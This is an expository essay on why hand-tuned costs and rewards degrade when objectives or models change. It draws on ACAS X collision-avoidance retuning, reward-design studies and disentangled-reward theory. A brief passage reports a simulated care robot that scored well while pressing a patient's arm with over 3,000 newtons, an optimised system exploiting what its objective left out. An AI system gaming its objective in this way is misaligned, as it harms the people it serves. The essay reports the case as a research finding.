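When two aircraft approach parallel runways side by side, TCAS alerts so often that pilots frequently switch off its resolution advisories. Around San Francisco, 92.6% of the advisories in one six-month period came during parallel approaches. ACAS X was meant to improve on TCAS, but its settings had been tuned for en-route flight and did not suit these approaches either. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* (Smith, 2013) retuned ACAS X for runways 3,000 feet apart.

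Smith first wrote down a score to minimise:

$$0.95 \times \text{risk ratio} + 0.05 \times \text{nuisance alert rate}$$

The nuisance alert rate is the share of harmless encounters in which the system issues an advisory. Out of 46 design parameters, Smith picked eight that seemed relevant, tested how strongly each affected the results, and kept five. A program then simulated 100,000 encounters for each of 120 combinations of their values, using a surrogate model to choose most of the combinations. The best combination had a risk ratio of 0.14% and a nuisance alert rate of 12.9%, compared with 0.49% and 35.8% for TCAS.

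Smith then put the en-route settings back one at a time. The last column applies the formula above to the results.

| Setting put back to its en-route value | Change made in retuning | Risk ratio | Nuisance alerts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.14% | 12.9% | 0.0078 |
| Cost of an alert | +50% | 0.14% | 20.5% | 0.0116 |
| Seconds of alerting allowed once aircraft are horizontally close | +67% | 0.70% | 10.7% | 0.0120 |
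| Vertical distance that counts as a conflict | −10% | 0.14% | 24.1% | 0.0134 |
| Horizontal distance that counts as a conflict | −72% | 0% | 51.6% | 0.0258 |
| Range at which the system changes how it estimates time to conflict | −33% | 0% | 70.9% | 0.0355 |

ACAS X scores worse than TCAS, which scores 0.0226, if either of the last two settings is left at its en-route value. Smith does not report a run with all five settings at their en-route values, and we can't add the separate losses because the settings interact.

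These are mainly upgrade losses. The traffic changed, but the designers still wanted few near collisions and few needless alerts. The alert cost, the only cost weight among the five, accounts for the smallest loss, so an engineer who retuned only the weights would have missed most of the available improvement.

The horizontal distance is also odd. Smith judged every version by the usual definition of a near collision, 500 feet horizontally, but the percentages imply that the en-route planner used about 1,000 feet and the retuned one used 278. Neither distance reflects a judgment about how close is too close.

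The coded alert cost doesn't match the written score either. The encounters included 1,429 that would have ended in a near collision without any system, so under the score one near collision is as bad as about 1,300 nuisance alerts. In the retuned planner, the ratio is about 265 to 1, ignoring its other costs. Using the score's ratio in the planner would have required an alert cost of about 0.0008. Smith's search went no lower than 0.0025, so nobody knows how large the loss would have been.

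In an appendix to the thesis, Smith came closer to a real replacement by repeating the search with other weights in the score. When safety counted for 97.5% instead of 95%, which roughly doubles its importance relative to alerts, the best combination had half the risk ratio and a nuisance alert rate of 17.0%. The alert cost only moved from 0.0038 to 0.0037, so an engineer who expected the new objective to show up in the cost with the matching name would have seen almost no change. The search instead changed the horizontal conflict distance from 278 feet to 382, along with other settings. Smith ran only one search for each version of the score, and many combinations scored almost equally well, so a second search might have reached the same result with different settings.

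We can also estimate how much worse the old settings would do under a new score. If alerts counted for 20%, the combination chosen for the original score would come to 0.0269, about 12% worse than the 0.0241 for the best combination listed from the same search. This estimate is rough because the two combinations differ by only five near collisions.

### Rewards tuned to one learning program

For a system that learns by trial and error, the designers' reward has to work with a particular learning algorithm. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a reward that works with one algorithm also works with another. This is another test of the upgrade loss, but it bears on planners only by analogy because it concerns learning systems.

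Their agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. The task objective is to go as many steps as possible without being hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers took the numbers from a short list and removed functions that obviously rewarded the wrong thing, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents with each function, under several settings of the same algorithm, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the task objective during training.

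The rankings had little in common. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.04 and 0.12 for settings that differed only in how much the agent discounted the future or how fast it learned. At 0.12, two rankings put a random pair of functions in the same order about 56% of the time, ignoring ties. The correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 across four algorithms, with 107 functions that experts had written. One function led to an average of 232,055 well-fed steps with one algorithm and 107 steps with another.

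Part of this may be noise, since ten agents per function is a small sample and many of the 107 functions are similar in quality. The score also counts every step of training, so a reward that produced the right behaviour slowly would rank low. However, for two of the four algorithms, the best function was the task objective itself, written as a reward with nothing added, which supports separateness.

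Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to design a reward for the same task. All but one added guidance to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn without it. Twenty-two people tried several functions and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a function that did much better than their submission with at least one standard algorithm. This is a broad definition of overfitting, because one better result with any of the three algorithms is enough. Still, people tuning a reward by hand had no easy way to notice the performance they were giving up.

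Rewards learned from human judgements can have the same weakness. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) that such a reward may work for the agent trained alongside it but fail to train a new agent from scratch.

### Rewards that stay right when the world changes

The upgrade loss should be zero when the reward is *disentangled*, a condition formally defined in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017). A reward $r'$ is disentangled with respect to a true reward $r$ and a set of transition rules if $r'$ and $r$ have the same optimal policy under every rule in the set. An engineer could then replace one model with another from that set without changing the reward.

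Their main theorem concerns a reward inferred from behaviour in a single world. Suppose the true and inferred rewards both depend only on the state, the inferred reward produces the optimal policy in that world, and all states are *linked*. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Then, by the theorem, the inferred reward equals the true one plus a constant, so it is also right in every other world.

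The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same optimal policy in one world differ by a term of the form $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')] - f(s)$, as in potential-based shaping. Both rewards ignore the action, so this term can't depend on it either. In a deterministic world, $f$ therefore has the same value in every state the agent can reach from $s$ in one step. The links connect all the states, so $f$ is constant, and so is the difference between the rewards.

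The condition as stated is not enough when outcomes are random. If a robot moves at random whatever action it chooses, all its states may be linked, but every reward produces the same policy, so we can't infer the true reward from its behaviour. The theorem is therefore safest to apply in deterministic worlds.

The first theorem excludes much of what engineers put in cost functions, because it requires a reward that depends only on the state. Penalties for control effort, abrupt steering or issuing an alert depend on the action. The theorem also requires all states to be linked, which fails when states include a countdown, such as the time until two aircraft might collide, because no state leads both to ten seconds left and to nine. A second theorem gives the converse, that a reward which is disentangled for all transition rules must depend only on the state. *f-IRL* (2020) restates it. This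 too holds only if the true reward depends on the state alone. Otherwise the true reward is a counterexample, since any reward, including one that penalizes actions, trivially agrees with itself under every transition rule. Both theorems also assume that the agent finds the optimal policy, so they guarantee nothing for a planner with a short horizon or a narrow candidate generator.

The definition does explain how a harmless bonus can become harmful. Suppose the delivery robot earns a potential-based bonus for getting closer to the library. If the program calculates the bonus from where the robot ends up, the bonus cancels along any route, whatever the world is like. But suppose an engineer stores the bonus with the action to save computing time, as "30 points for turning left at the fountain". If the university later closes that path and the left turn leads to a dead end, the robot still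 collects 30 points for making it.

Fu and colleagues tested the idea by inferring rewards in one simulated world and using them to train an agent in another. In a maze, they moved the gap in a wall from one side to the other. When the inferred reward could depend on the agent's actions, the new agent followed the old path, which was now blocked. With their own method and a reward that depended only on the state, the agent consistently reached the goal. They also disabled two legs of a four-legged robot that had learned to run. With the state-only reward, it learned to crawl forwards, which it did not do with any of the other methods they report. It scored 130, far below the 316 it scored with the true reward, so the transfer was incomplete.

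### Deriving the settings from a written objective

Defenders of the middle view can accept all this evidence and draw a practical conclusion from it. Engineers should stop treating the coded cost as the objective. They should write the task objective down as a separate measure of the finished system's behaviour, and have a program produce everything that depends on it:

$$(\text{weights},\ \text{terminal cost},\ \text{heuristics}) = D(J,\ \text{model},\ \text{search})$$

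Let $J$ be the written measure and $D$ the derivation program. To replace the objective, people edit $J$ and rerun $D$. If they change the model instead, they leave $J$ alone and rerun $D$. They don't need to interpret the weights, just as programmers don't need to work out what a program is meant to do from its compiled machine code. Customisable route planning already works this way for one kind of objective, as does Smith's search for five settings of ACAS X.

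Research on learning systems has gone further in automating the step from $J$ to a reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares methods in which a language model writes a reward function, a program trains an agent with it, and the model revises the function based on the results. These methods score task performance separately from the reward. In one round on a button-pressing task, the model wrote eight functions that all passed the initial checks, but the agents trained with them succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time, so the separate score was needed to choose among the functions.

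A driving example in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* comes close to fully replacing the objective. The researchers wanted both an aggressive driver and a timid one in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. For each style, they stated preferences between recorded races, fitted two reward weights to those preferences, and trained new drivers.

| Reward weight | Default | Aggressive | Timid |
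|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Penalty for collisions | 0.5 | about 0 | 2.4 |

The aggressive drivers had many more collisions and attempted many more overtakes than the other kind. The weights are readable in this case, though the researchers kept the other weights fixed and had to train each driver from scratch.

Automation also saves people a lot of work. In the same paper, 11 practitioners tuned eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft, making 40 to 50 adjustments each on average. Those who could see a score for how well their weights agreed with an expert's preferences produced landers that reached the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Landers using weights fitted automatically to 148 of the expert's preferences reached it 70% of the time. Those using the task's standard reward reached it 100% of the time, so automatic fitting still did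 worse than a careful designer.

For some objectives, the derivation can be simpler. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) proposes using constraints to specify behaviour more directly. The university might ask for the fastest deliveries that average no more than two seconds near people per trip. A program could then raise the crowding weight whenever the measured average was above two seconds and lower it whenever the average was below, so the university would need to discuss only the two-second limit. Roy also concludes that no method of specifying rewards suits every application.

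The main burden is computing time. Lepird (2015), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, reports that evaluating one set of ACAS X parameters took about 20 minutes on 512 computers. At that rate, a search of 120 combinations takes 40 hours. The system's performance also varies far from smoothly with the coded rewards, so a program can't simply follow the slope from the old settings to the new ones. For equipment that regulators have to approve, every derivation also creates a new system to test.

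### Where derivation fails

$D$ has to run on the real machine if there is no simulator. If the simulator is poor, $D$ will choose weights that compensate for its errors, which recreates the original problem in the simulator. Smith's encounters all had runways 3,000 feet apart, so the retuned settings may not suit the parallel runways that are only 700 feet apart.

The derivation can also exploit whatever the written objective leaves out. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Nine simulated humanoids earned at least 75% of the available score on their tasks, but the raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, and both had helped write the paper, but it is hard to imagine anyone disagreeing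 that the force on the arm was unacceptable. A hand-tuner watching the robot would have noticed the problem, which is an advantage of tuning by hand.

A third danger is overfitting to the test cases. Smith checked for this with two new sets of encounters, built from a different model of how aircraft fly. The retuned system still outperformed TCAS in both, with nuisance alert rates of 2.2% and 4.2%, compared with 13.3% and 18.1% for TCAS. It did less well in a worst-case test where one aircraft turned steadily towards the other at three degrees per second. The alert came about a second too late, and the aircraft passed 63 feet apart vertically.

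The derivation procedure itself can overfit the tasks it was developed on. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices for such procedures on nine tasks, and only four of the choices clearly helped. But a combination of simple choices developed on four tasks also did well on others, so a procedure doesn't have to be rebuilt for every objective.

Finally, people may tune $J$ as they once tuned the weights. Smith settled on 95% and 5% after trying several versions of the score and rejecting those that produced too many alerts or near collisions. This is a sensible way to find out what one wants, but it makes the percentages depend partly on what this version of ACAS X could achieve, and a better version might need different ones. Lepird tried to reduce this dependence by asking aviation experts to choose between pairs of designs based on their performance, then inferring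 a score from the choices. Because the experts were comparing outcomes, their answers should remain usable when the planner changes.

### Changes that are safe without retuning

Some edits to a coded cost need no new derivation, provided certain conditions hold.

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Multiplying every cost by the same positive number | No other part contains a fixed amount in the old units, such as the 1 that LAMA adds to each action |
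| Adding a potential term | The program computes it from the state reached, and it has the same value wherever a plan can end |
| Raising some costs | The model is right about what they depend on, and an exact search with an admissible heuristic runs to the end |
| Setting a new goal in a planning file | The file describes the world correctly, the planner recomputes its heuristics, and its search is exact |
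| Forbidding more kinds of plan | A separate, reliable check enforces the ban; performance may still suffer |

The first two leave the task objective as it was, so the only real replacements on the list are the last three.

Small changes of any kind to the objective are often safe too. If the ideal setting shifts slightly, the loss from keeping the old setting usually grows roughly with the square of the shift, so halving the change in the objective cuts the loss to about a quarter. This reasoning fails when the planner chooses between separate options, because gradually changing a weight may have no effect until one more small change switches the robot to a different route.

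An engineer can look for such switches by running the planner on recorded situations with the old cost and then the new one, and examining every case where its choice changes. Cases where the choice should have changed but didn't are harder to find, especially when the candidate generator never proposes the better plan.
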